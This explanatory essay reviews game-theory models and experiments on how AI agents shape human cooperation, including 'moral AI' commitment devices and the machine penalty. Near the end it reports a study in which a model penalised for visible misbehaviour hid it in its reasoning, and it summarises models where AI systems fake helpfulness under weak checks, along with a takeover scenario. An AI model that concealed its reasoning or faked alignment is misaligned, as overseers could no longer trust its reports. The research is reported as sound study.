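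Neutral bots help by reducing contact between cooperators and defectors. But Fu and colleagues find that too many bots of either kind reduce cooperation. In simulations with b = 3.5c, cooperation peaks when bots occupy 40–50% of the network. Beyond that, many people have only one human neighbour left to copy, so payoffs have little influence on whom they imitate. According to the formulas, cooperation then falls, but only towards 50%.

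If people don't copy the bots, bots can promote cooperation in a well-mixed population only by affecting cooperators and defectors differently. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) describes bots that don't play but change everyone's payoff by the same amount. These bots make no significant difference to cooperation in a well-mixed population, because the gap between cooperators' and defectors' payoffs stays the same.

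### The same agents in a different game

Whether a fixed agent helps also depends on the game. *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compares cooperating and defecting agents in three games. When people can't copy the agents, neither kind changes the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection always wins.

In the Stag Hunt, the game the children played with the robot, Guo and colleagues' payoffs make cooperating the better choice once a third of the population cooperates. One cooperating agent for every two people guarantees that share, so everyone ends up cooperating, however many people cooperated at first. With two defecting agents per person, cooperation can't be sustained.

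The Snowdrift game reverses the result. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would prefer the other to clear it, but shoveling alone is better than staying stuck. With Guo and colleagues' payoffs, people cooperate until 71% of the population does. They all cooperate when there are two defecting agents for every five people, and all defect when there are five cooperating agents for every two people.

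Guo and colleagues present defecting agents as catalysts for cooperation here. With exactly two agents for every five people, every person cooperates, so a designer who counted only human cooperators would call this a success. But cooperators still make up 71% of the whole population, agents included. People are doing the shovelling that the agents won't do, and their average payoff is 0.86, the same as without any agents. With more defecting agents, it falls.

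When people can copy the agents and imitation is weak, cooperating agents do better in all three games, including Snowdrift.

### Agents that learn or use language

Dasgupta and Musolesi replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive. They compared direct punishment, where agents punish their own partners, with third-party punishment, where agents punish others for how they treated someone else. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and using both produced the most. But the population's total rewards were significantly higher with direct punishment. More cooperation can therefore come with lower total rewards if punishment takes away more than the extra cooperation adds.

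Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, try to reduce this cost. Their learning agents vary how likely they are to punish and match the penalty to the severity of the defection. Tang and colleagues report more cooperation than with existing methods in several simulated dilemmas, but these results don't show how people would respond to such agents.

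*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) tested punishment among agents run by the language model Llama 3. Eight agents repeatedly ate out in groups of four and split the bill, so each could order an expensive meal partly at the others' expense. Some had instructions to punish anyone who did this. "Moralists" also had to punish agents who failed to punish. "Reluctant cooperators" ordered expensive meals until another agent punished them.

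When the researchers let the model choose the size of the penalties, reluctant cooperators took over. When a penalty cost its target three or six times what it cost the punisher, the punishing strategies took over. These results agree with older mathematical models, but they are weak evidence that punishment works among language models, because the prompts specified which strategy each agent followed and a programmed Fermi rule determined when agents switched. The model mainly had to follow its instructions, which it did reliably.

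The study also included only six runs of ten rounds, one for each combination of starting strategies and penalties. In one starting group, the larger penalty led every agent to become a moralist, while the smaller one left a mixture of punishing strategies. In the other group, the results were reversed. With a single run of each combination, chance could easily explain the difference, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call the results preliminary.

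## When users choose which AI acts for them

In the models so far, someone outside the population decides how many AI agents there are and how they behave. But people choose which AI products they use, so a design can support cooperation only while people want to use it. Ao and Wu (2026) model this choice in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. In their model, an AI that can only cooperate makes cooperation between strangers possible, but eventually loses all its users.

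The AI now acts for a person instead of being a separate player. Each person's agent deals with another person's agent, and the two people receive the payoffs.

### Why people who want to cooperate defect

Suppose Ana and Carla run small firms that would both gain from exchanging sales data. Each can cooperate by sending real figures or defect by sending worthless ones. The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

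Some people are selfish and care only about these points. Others are conditional cooperators, who also get satisfaction worth b points when both sides cooperate. (This b is different from the benefit b in the donation game.) With b = 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to Ana, which is more than the 5 she would get by cheating. But she gets no such satisfaction from cooperating with someone who cheats her.

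Ana can't tell whether a stranger is selfish. If she thinks the stranger will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth q(R + b) + (1 − q)S to her and defecting is worth qT + (1 − q)P. She therefore cooperates only if q is at least

κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S).

With these payoffs, κ is 1/(6 − 5 + 1), or one half. Suppose conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population. Even if all of them cooperated, a stranger would cooperate only 40% of the time, so Ana defects. Carla reasons the same way, and they get 1 point each, although both would have preferred to cooperate.

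Above one half, conditional cooperators can cooperate without any help. They may still fail to, because if everyone expects defection, everyone defects.

### What a visible constraint adds

Ao and Wu let people choose between two free AI agents. The "moral AI" can only cooperate, like a Samaritan AI, and the unconstrained AI does whatever its user prefers. Both sides choose an AI, see each other's choice, and then act.

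The moral AI is a commitment device, which limits your own options so that other people can rely on you. Ao and Wu compare it to a bond that you forfeit if you break a contract. If Ana uses it, Carla knows that Ana will cooperate, even if she knows nothing about Ana's character. Carla then cooperates too, even if her own AI is unconstrained, because she prefers 6 to 5.

Using the moral AI also has a cost. Suppose nobody uses it yet and everyone defects. If Ana adopts it, every conditional cooperator she meets will cooperate, and she gains R + b − P, or 5. Every selfish person will cheat her, and she loses P − S, or 1. If conditional cooperators are a share x of the population, adopting is worthwhile when x(R + b − P) exceeds (1 − x)(P − S), which simplifies to

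x > (P − S) / (R + b − S).

Here the cutoff is one sixth. Between one sixth and one half, the moral AI therefore produces cooperation that would not otherwise exist.

Not every conditional cooperator adopts the moral AI. Ana would cooperate with another moral-AI user anyway, so the constraint benefits her only when she meets a conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI. As more conditional cooperators switch to the moral AI, selfish people make up a growing share of those still using unconstrained AI. Adoption stops rising when only one in six of those users is a conditional cooperator. Selfish people never adopt the moral AI because they would lose the chance to cheat its users.

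### How the moral AI loses its users

The table shows average points per meeting in the example as conditional cooperators become rarer. The averages are calculated from Ao and Wu's formulas and exclude the additional satisfaction b.

| Conditional cooperators | Share of them using moral AI | Share of everyone using it | Average for conditional cooperators | Average for selfish people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
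| 40% | 70% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

At 40%, both kinds of people earn more than the 1 point they would get without the moral AI. But selfish people gain more, because they get 5 points from every moral-AI user they meet.

Ao and Wu assume that people's preferences determine how they behave, and that preferences that lead to more points slowly become more common. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach. The satisfaction b influences what Ana does but doesn't help her preferences spread. In this model the mix of selfish and cooperative people changes, whereas in the earlier models people copied strategies.

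Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer, and fewer of those who remain find the moral AI worth using. When they are down to one sixth of the population, nobody uses it and everybody defects. Everybody then earns the same, so the share of conditional cooperators neither falls further nor recovers. Ao and Wu call the technology "self-liquidating". Nobody cooperates at the start or the end of this example, but the share of conditional cooperators falls from 40% to 17%.

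Selfish people can exploit cooperators without AI too. If conditional cooperators make up 60% of the population and cooperate unaided, they average 1.8 points and selfish people average 3.4. Without the moral AI, the share of conditional cooperators would stop falling at about one half, where cooperation stops. The moral AI keeps both cooperation and exploitation going below that point. The more highly people value mutual cooperation, the further the share falls. With b = 7, some people would still use the moral AI when the share is 11%, and the decline would end at 10%.

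How much this matters depends on whether preferences follow earnings. Suppose people instead adopted the preferences of whoever seemed most satisfied. Counting b, a conditional cooperator in the 40% case averages 2.4, compared with 2.12 for a selfish person. Conditional cooperators stay ahead at every share above one sixth, so they would become more common. Comparing satisfaction between people is questionable, but people also learn values from parents and friends, who need not be the highest earners they know.

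Ao and Wu prove which way the population moves but not how fast, so a moral AI might remain useful for a very long time. In their model, people meet strangers once, at random, and have no reputations. Tom therefore loses no future help by sending Carla worthless figures, though he could under indirect reciprocity.

People's preferences could also change faster, within a single interaction, but Ao and Wu's model keeps them fixed. They cite experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people requested more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal than when they had to dictate each action.

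### Constraints that are hidden or sometimes fail

In practice, Carla may not know which AI Ana is using. Ao and Wu let each side see the other's choice with probability ρ. When Carla doesn't see that Ana's AI has to cooperate, she defects, and Ana gets nothing. The adoption cutoff rises to

(P − S) / (ρ(R + b − S)),

provided that ρ is high enough, which in this example means above one third. If people see the choice half the time, the cutoff is one third instead of one sixth.

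Hiding the constraint therefore preserves more conditional cooperators, because they stop using the moral AI sooner and selfish people have fewer chances to exploit them. But it also prevents cooperation. If a quarter of the population are conditional cooperators, some of them cooperate when everyone can see the constraint, but none do when people see it only half the time. Hiding the constraint is better if you care more about how many people remain willing to cooperate than about how they behave now.

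A constraint may also be visible but imperfect. Suppose the moral AI fails to enforce cooperation with probability φ, leaving its user free to defect, and others know φ but not whether it failed this time. The cutoff becomes

(1 − φ)(P − S) / ((1 − φ)(R + b − S) + φ(T − P)).

At a failure rate of 10%, it falls slightly, from 16.7% to 15.5%. Occasional failures make the moral AI more attractive, because conditional cooperators still trust it and Ana can sometimes protect herself. When her AI fails and she faces someone with an unconstrained AI, she defects, since that person is probably selfish. Occasionally that person is Carla, who cooperated because she trusted the moral AI. People keep using a slightly unreliable moral AI for longer, so conditional cooperators decline further.

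This result applies to failure rates below one third with these payoffs. At higher rates, selfish people might start using the moral AI themselves, because they would gain other people's trust and could still often cheat.

### Refusing users of unconstrained AI

So far, Ana has had to deal with everyone she meets. Ao and Wu also consider what happens if either side can refuse to deal after seeing the other's AI. If either refuses, both get a fallback payoff o, which is better than being cheated but worse than mutual cooperation. In this example, o = 0.5.

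If everyone uses the moral AI and refuses anyone who doesn't, everyone earns 3 points. If Tom then switches to an unconstrained AI so that he can cheat, everyone refuses him and he gets 0.5. So he keeps the moral AI, even though he is selfish. Selfish people and conditional cooperators now earn the same, so the decline stops. This works no matter how few conditional cooperators there are, because the moral AI makes selfish people cooperate too.

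Refusing also benefits the person who refuses. Ana would expect anyone with an unconstrained AI to cheat, which would leave her with 0, whereas refusing gives her 0.5. Unlike the punishers in the earlier models, she gives up nothing.

However, people with the right to refuse may not use it. In the original case with 40% conditional cooperators, one in six users of unconstrained AI is a conditional cooperator, who will cooperate with Ana's moral AI. Meeting a user of unconstrained AI is therefore worth 6 × 1/6, or 1, to her on average. That is more than 0.5, so she accepts, and selfish people go on exploiting her.

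Even with a better fallback (o = 2), an equilibrium in which moral-AI users accept users of unconstrained AI still exists whenever conditional cooperators make up more than a third of the population.

Refusal can even cause the share of conditional cooperators to fall. Suppose they make up only 10% of people and the fallback is 0.5 again. If they all use the moral AI and refuse everyone else, they average 0.75 points, because they turn away nine people out of ten. Selfish people average 0.95, mostly from defecting against each other. Conditional cooperators keep using the moral AI because they value mutual cooperation so highly, but their share falls. Without the right to refuse, nobody would have used the moral AI when conditional cooperators were this rare, and their share would not have fallen.

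The outcome therefore depends on how many people refuse together. With these payoffs, selfish people do better by joining once more than a sixth of the population uses the moral AI and refuses everyone else. Conditional cooperators, at 40% of the population, could easily reach that number, but only if they all started refusing at about the same time. A person who refuses alone misses out on users who would have cooperated. A trading platform that admitted only agents with the constraint could solve this, since its members wouldn't have to wait for each other.

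Ao and Wu don't include a discriminatory AI among the choices, and adding one would change the result. This AI would cooperate only with agents of the same design and defect against the rest. When conditional cooperators are too rare to cooperate unaided, it would earn Tom 3 points from each fellow user, where an unconstrained AI would earn him 1. Both AIs would earn him the same from everyone else. Selfish people and conditional cooperators would both want the discriminatory AI, and nobody could exploit its users.

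Ao and Wu cite similar earlier work by Tennenholtz, in which programs sustain cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma by reading each other's code. This agent avoids the recognition problem of the earlier discriminatory agents because it only has to identify which AI the stranger is using.

### Does competition favour unconstrained AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour AI agents with weaker constraints. He points out that AI systems vary, that new ones resemble earlier ones, and that some spread more than others, which is all that natural selection requires. Companies adopt whatever works best and copy their rivals. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law will generally outperform one told never to break it, because it can break the law when that is profitable, even if it rarely does.

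His evidence that competition already erodes safety is mostly historical. Developers moved from rule-based programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose workings people could inspect, to deep learning, which performs better but is much harder to understand. He also describes how agents with weak constraints would take over, but he calls this scenario hypothetical and speculative.

Having more options can hurt someone when other people respond to what she is able to do, though not when she decides alone and can ignore the options she doesn't want. In the example with 40% conditional cooperators, if everyone uses unconstrained AI, everyone earns 1 point. The first person to switch to the moral AI earns 1.2, even without counting b, because conditional cooperators start cooperating with her. So a constraint can be a competitive advantage, a possibility missing from Hendrycks's argument.

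In the long run, though, only unconstrained AI remains in Ao and Wu's basic model. Ao and Wu note that Hendrycks predicts the same direction, but for almost the opposite reason. In their model, the moral AI loses its users because it works well enough for selfish people to profit from it. Hendrycks also claims more broadly that AI systems themselves will become selfish towards humans. The model doesn't support that claim, since its AI agents have no aims of their own.

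In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich dispute the broader claim. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people choose the traits they want, such as obedience and lack of aggression. They conclude that market competition need not produce selfish machines, but they agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that selecting AI for usefulness makes it submissive towards its users, even sycophantic. Boudry reports in *What Does AI Want?* that three biologists and AI researchers have since challenged the reassuring view in a scientific journal, which also published his response and their reply.

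Even if Boudry and Friederich are right, an AI's obedience to its user doesn't protect other people. Tom's unconstrained AI is perfectly domesticated, and it sends Carla worthless figures because he wants it to.

### Helping only the AI systems that help people

In Ao and Wu's model, users decide which AI design survives. Lo and Zhao (2026) ask in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* whether people can keep AI beneficial by helping only the systems that help them. People are now the discriminators, and AI systems cooperate or defect.

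In the model, families of AI systems compete for resources to make more copies. An "aligned" copy uses a fraction c of its resources to serve people, while a "self-directed" copy uses everything to make more copies. Occasionally, a failure hits a whole family at once, and people help to restore it. They favour aligned copies with accuracy s, where s = 1/2 means they favour neither kind.

If people help all copies equally, competition never favours alignment. Aligned systems may make people richer and better able to maintain AI, but self-directed systems share that benefit without paying for it. If people instead give additional resources worth B to the copies they favour, competition leads to full alignment when

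(2s − 1)B ≥ c.

The same factor appeared when discriminatory agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma misjudged people with an error rate ε. It was 1 − 2ε there, which equals 2s − 1 here because ε is 1 − s.

Alignment can survive even without these additional resources, because an aligned family recovers better after a failure, though it grows more slowly in ordinary times. Suppose failures happen in 2% of development cycles, helping people uses 10% of a system's resources, and the systems can't restore themselves. If people judge perfectly, competition favours families in which 20% of copies are aligned. That share falls to 8% if they are 90% accurate, and to zero if they are less than about 86% accurate. If the systems can restore themselves even a fifth as well as people can restore them, alignment disappears however accurately people judge.

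Hendrycks makes a similar point, that AI systems have reason to reciprocate people's help only while people have something to offer.

People may also stop being selective about which systems they help. Finding out which ones deserve help takes effort, so if everyone shares the benefits equally, selective people face the same free-rider problem as punishers, and selectivity gradually disappears. If selective people keep part of the benefit for themselves, selectivity can spread, but only when enough people are already selective.

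Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because the quantities involved are hard to estimate. They also assume in their model that self-directed AI harms people. Still, their results suggest that people who want to reward good AI systems need to judge them quite accurately, and to keep doing so after the systems become less dependent on people.

### What people would need to check

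For a moral AI to work as a commitment, Carla has to know that Ana's agent can't defect. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, as a step toward this. It requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" listing its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. They acknowledge that the card doesn't certify what the agent can't do.

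Even if Carla knew which company provided Ana's agent, she would also need to know how Ana had configured it, because two agents running the same model may behave differently. According to Ao and Wu, OpenAI and Anthropic each combine fixed rules with behaviour that businesses or users can adjust, and Google lets developers change how strictly Gemini filters several kinds of harmful content.

The constraint would also have to cover this deal. A rule against helping with serious crimes doesn't cover sending worthless sales figures. Someone would have to define what counts as defecting in each kind of exchange, which is easy in a Prisoner's Dilemma but often difficult in business. Ana would also have to be unable to get around her agent, for example by editing the figures before it sends them.

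If agents refuse to help anyone without a certificate, people have a reason to forge one. Suppose everyone uses the discriminatory design described above and honest users earn 3 points. If Tom presents a forged certificate, he gets 5 points when it goes undetected and 1 when it is caught. Assuming he faces no other penalty, forging earns him more on average than honesty unless checks catch at least half of forgeries. If they catch fewer, the design's users become as easy to exploit as Samaritans.

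Lo and Zhao show that harsher penalties may not fix weak checks. In one of their examples, helping people reduces an AI system's growth by 10%, faking help reduces it by 15%, and evaluators misjudge 10% of systems. Genuinely helpful systems grow fastest when the penalty for being judged unhelpful is between about 12% and 56% of growth. Below this range, systems do better by ignoring people and accepting the penalty. Above it, they do better by faking, because evaluators sometimes penalize honest systems by mistake but never catch fakes in this model.

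Some evidence of this comes from real systems. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a model was strongly penalised when its written reasoning showed misbehaviour. The model hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. An evaluator who relied on that reasoning would have certified the model.

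## How people respond to selective machines in experiments

In many experiments, people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine than with another person, a gap that researchers call the machine penalty. Any selective agent would have to work with people who behave this way, but the simulated people in most of the models treat an AI agent like anyone else.

### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

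*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (April 2026) compares how people respond to three kinds of agent. The researchers recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities, with an average age of 20. Each student played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new anonymous partner every round. Before choosing, each partner sent the other two messages. Students received 15 yuan for taking part and 0.06 yuan per point, and earned 63 yuan on average, including bonuses.

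A quarter of the students played with other students. The rest played with agents running on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, each instructed to play one of three characters. The selfish agent pursued its own score, and the cooperative agent tried to maximise the joint result. The fair agent considered both sides' interests but slightly favoured its own. Half of the students knew whether their partners were "humans" or "intelligent machines", while the other half knew only that a partner could be either.

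Students who knew they were playing with machines cooperated with fair agents about as often as students did with each other. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents and about one standard deviation less with selfish agents. The main results were the same among students who didn't know what their partners were.

The researchers found no significant difference in cooperation between fair agents and humans. They estimated 0.11 standard deviations less cooperation with fair agents, but with 144 students in each group, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.34 less to 0.12 more. There could therefore still be a modest penalty for fair agents, although it is probably smaller than the one for cooperative agents.

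Although the totals were similar, students agreed to cooperate with fair agents more often than with each other, and then broke more of their agreements with the agents.

Cooperative agents always kept their promises but did worse than fair agents, which sometimes broke theirs. People who read the fair agents' written reasoning judged that the agents broke promises mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result. Across all three agent characters, students cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises. If the published coefficients apply to raw frequencies, cooperation peaked when agents broke about 18% of their promises.

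The curve pools the three characters, so it may only reflect that students responded best to the fair one. The researchers did not vary promise-breaking by itself, and they describe their findings as correlational, so it would be a mistake to design an agent to lie one time in six on this basis. They suggest that people are willing to cooperate but ready to stop when others don't, and that fair agents came closest to this familiar human pattern.

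### How a fair agent differs from a discriminatory one

Unlike discriminatory agents, the fair agents had no instruction to help cooperators and refuse defectors. A fair agent exchanged messages with a stranger and then chose without knowing what the stranger would do, so it could defect against someone who was about to cooperate. It also gave its own score slight priority, which a discriminatory agent has no reason to do.

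The students' incentives also differed from those in the models. The student and the agent chose at the same time, and students did not expect to meet the same agent again, so a student earned more by defecting whatever kind of agent she faced. The payoffs that make discriminatory AI work in the models therefore can't explain why students cooperated with fair agents.

Students rated the fair agents as more trustworthy, likable and fair than human partners, which suggests that people don't necessarily resent a machine that sometimes refuses to cooperate. But the experiment measured only how students treated the agents, so it could not show whether meeting a fair agent made them treat other students better.

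### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to defect, or because they expect machines to cooperate and see a chance to profit. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested these two explanations in *Algorithm exploitation*, using nine experiments with almost 2,000 workers from the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk.

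In the first four experiments, participants played one game once, for 2 cents a point, knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers told them the AI was being developed to reason similarly to humans. This was roughly true, since they had programmed it to cooperate as often as people did in the same game, rather than always, as a Samaritan would.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, giving both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses whether both get 70 points or she gets 100 and her partner gets nothing. The Prisoner's Dilemma used the same four payoffs. Chicken is another name for the Snowdrift game.

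| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from people in every game, so distrust doesn't explain these gaps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 59% expected a person to cooperate and 52% expected an AI to. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a person but 54% with an AI.

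The second player's choice in the Trust game gives the clearest evidence, because she already knows that her partner has cooperated. Her position is close to that of a person dealing with a Samaritan, whose help is certain. Two thirds of second players took everything from an AI that had trusted them, for an extra 60 cents. The other third cooperated, although someone who cared only about payoffs would always defect in that position.

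The evidence for a gap is weaker in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken than in Trust. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken results would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5% level, while the Trust result would remain highly significant.

In another experiment with 326 participants, the partner could take a risk out of kindness, with nothing extra to gain. The participant then chose either to split $2 equally with the partner or to keep it all. Of the participants who reached this choice, 43% shared with a kind person and 22% with a kind AI. Those who kept everything felt much less guilty when the partner was an AI.

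Karpus and colleagues also repeated the Trust and Chicken games with 636 new participants. They told half of them that the AI earned money for an institution, and told the others nothing about how it reasoned. People still took advantage of the AI in the Trust game, though less clearly in Chicken.

Karpus and colleagues warn that if companies and legislators tell everyone that AI will always be benevolent, people may exploit it more readily. This is an argument for some selectiveness, and the table gives some reason to think it could work. The gap was small or absent for first players in the Trust game and for everyone in the Stag Hunt, where people who expected cooperation gained by cooperating themselves. A discriminatory agent puts people in a similar position, since they get its help only if they cooperate.

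### Japan and the United States

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* repeated an earlier study's Trust game and Prisoner's Dilemma in Japan in the summer of 2021. The 600 Japanese participants, recruited through Yahoo! Crowdsourcing, read translated instructions and received ¥50 plus up to ¥200 depending on the game. The 604 American participants were those who had played these two games in the earlier study, so the comparison adds no new evidence about Americans.

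In Japan, 56% of second players in the Trust game shared with an AI that had trusted them, compared with 34% in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with people 41% of the time and with AI agents 42% of the time.

Despite these figures, Japan may still have a machine penalty. When the researchers combined second players in the Trust game with Prisoner's Dilemma players who expected cooperation, 69% cooperated with a person and 61% with an AI. This gap was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculate that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. There is much stronger evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least in the Trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

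Guilt may be part of the reason. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 2.5. Americans reported 0.7 after exploiting an AI and 1.5 after exploiting a person. The researchers note that this is only a correlation, so guilt might not be what held people back. One possible explanation is that more people in Japan believe robots can have feelings, but this is speculative.

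The Chinese students cooperated less with cooperative agents than with each other, so the contrast is not simply between East Asia and the West. If these national differences hold up, the same Samaritan agent could sustain mutual cooperation in one country and mostly lose out in another.

### When the machine acts for a person

Nobody lost money when participants exploited the AI in the main Trust and Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. But in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT make decisions for real participants, who received the resulting payoffs. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five games online. In the treatments where participants knew about the AI, each made one choice in case their partner decided personally and another in case ChatGPT decided for the partner.

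In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated 56% of the time when the other player made their own decision and 49% when ChatGPT decided on that player's behalf. With ChatGPT deciding, cooperation in the Stag Hunt fell from 76% to 70%, and the share of first players who trusted the other side in a Trust Game fell from 74% to 62%. People cooperate and trust less even when a person bears the cost, and even when they know that person deliberately left the decision to ChatGPT.

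These results make it less reassuring that Karpus and colleagues found no significant gap in the Stag Hunt in 2021. The estimated gap was six percentage points in both studies, but Dvorak and colleagues could detect it because more than 1,900 people made both choices, whereas the earlier experiment had 205 participants. People may therefore be somewhat less willing to cooperate with a machine even when they would gain from mutual cooperation.

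Participants in the two studies also differed in how much they trusted the AI. The 2021 participants expected it to behave like a person, perhaps because the researchers had told them it was being developed to reason like one. Participants in the 2025 study knew they were dealing with ChatGPT and rated it less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. A discriminatory agent can motivate people to cooperate only if they believe it will reward them, so its reputation may matter as much as the rule it follows.

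People behaved no worse when they couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a similar result from 2019: participants in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated more with bots than with people, but not when they knew they were playing with bots. Hiding that an agent is a machine might therefore avoid this loss of cooperation, but only by misleading people.

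Attaching consequences to people's behaviour may be a more acceptable remedy. Yasseri and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Makovi and colleagues in which rewards and punishments reduced the bias against partners people assumed were machines. This result is encouraging because selective agents also attach consequences to behaviour, but the experiments didn't test such agents directly.

### Programs that extort and programs that forgive

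A machine that deals with the same person many times can respond to how she has treated it, so it doesn't need to know her reputation. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested four programs that do this in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*. Sixty first-year biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one program. They knew there would be many rounds, but the researchers didn't tell them how many, or that the opponent was a program.

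According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, each player earned 30 cents per round when both cooperated and 10 cents when both defected. When only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the cooperator earned nothing.

The programs looked only at the previous round and then cooperated with a fixed probability for each possible result. Press and Dyson had shown that, with the right probabilities, one player can impose a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run average earnings, whatever the other player does. For an extortionate program, in cents per round, the relation is

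person's earnings − 10 = s × (program's earnings − 10).

With s = 1/3, the person gains one cent over mutual defection for every three cents that the program gains. For a generous program, the relation is

30 − person's earnings = s × (30 − program's earnings).

Here the program bears most of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. The strong versions used s = 1/3 and the mild versions s = 2/3. Their published probabilities imply the following long-run results:

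| Program | Helps someone who always cooperates | Helps someone who always defects | She earns by always cooperating | She earns by always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 64% of rounds | never | 19 cents | 10 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 85% | never | 25 cents | 10 cents |
| Mildly generous | 100% | 14% | 30 cents | 16 cents |
| Strongly generous | 100% | 31% | 30 cents | 22 cents |

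All four programs make cooperation profitable, and the reward for cooperating is almost the same in the extortionate and generous versions. Students cooperated 34% of the time with the extortionate programs and 68% of the time with the generous ones, although payoffs alone should have led them to learn to cooperate with both. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous one.

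This resistance cost students 1.1 cents a round for each ten-percentage-point drop in their cooperation, and it cost the strongly extortionate program about 2.9 cents. The extortionate programs always earned more on average than their own opponents, but they earned about 20 cents a round, while the generous programs earned almost 24.

Hilbe and colleagues think fairness mattered, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Students also tended to mirror their opponent, cooperating 81% of the time after it cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. The generous programs encouraged such students to cooperate by opening with cooperation and always returning it. The extortionate programs discouraged them by opening with defection and sometimes defecting after the student cooperated.

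The strongly extortionate program treats people much as a discriminatory agent would if it mistook 36% of cooperators for defectors but never mistook a defector for a cooperator. The strongly generous program resembles an agent that mistakes 31% of defectors for cooperators and never refuses a cooperator. In the one-shot model, the two kinds of error weaken the incentive to cooperate by the same amount. But the students' behaviour suggests that, among real people, refusing a cooperator does more damage than helping a defector. A designer who can't avoid errors should probably let the agent help more defectors if that means it refuses fewer cooperators.

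### When people know it is a machine

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found an important exception in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. They tested the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs with 256 students, varying whether the students knew their opponent was a computer and whether they played 60 or 500 rounds. Each of the eight combinations had 32 students. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the German experiment, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation.

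In three of the four settings, students again cooperated more with the generous program. In the fourth, where they knew they were facing a computer and had 500 rounds, they cooperated about equally with both programs (68% with the extortionate one and 65% with the generous one). Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. The extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round, compared with 2.26 for the generous one.

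Wang and colleagues suggest that people may demand less fairness from a machine, and that they need time to work out a rule that involves chance. Neither knowing that they faced a machine nor having more time was enough by itself. Fairness may therefore matter most in short interactions, or when people think they are facing another person. Someone who interacts with an AI agent a few dozen times may never discover that cooperating with it benefits them.

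Students cooperated equally with the two programs but earned less with the extortionate one. By the straight-line relations, they averaged about 1.6 points a round with it and 2.8 with the generous program. A company could therefore report high cooperation with its agent even if the agent received most of the gains. The same problem arose with selective offers in the Ultimatum Game.

### Isolating defectors or keeping them connected

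Machines can also affect cooperation by changing who deals with whom. Two studies tested this in networks where people could help their neighbours at a cost to themselves.

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network engineering using autonomous agents increases cooperation in human groups*, recruited 1,024 people for 64 networks and added bots to some of them. The most successful bots intervened when people chose their partners, so that cooperators could form clusters. Cooperation rose from 60.4% at baseline to 79.4% at the end, although it usually declines over time in such games.

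Bots that played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, were less successful. Tit-for-tat is closer to discriminatory AI because it withholds help from defectors but leaves people's other relationships as they are.

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a "social planner" on simulated groups to recommend making or breaking links. They tested it with 208 people in 13 groups, who played for money. Those groups ended with 77.7% cooperation, compared with 42.8% in 11 groups whose links never changed.

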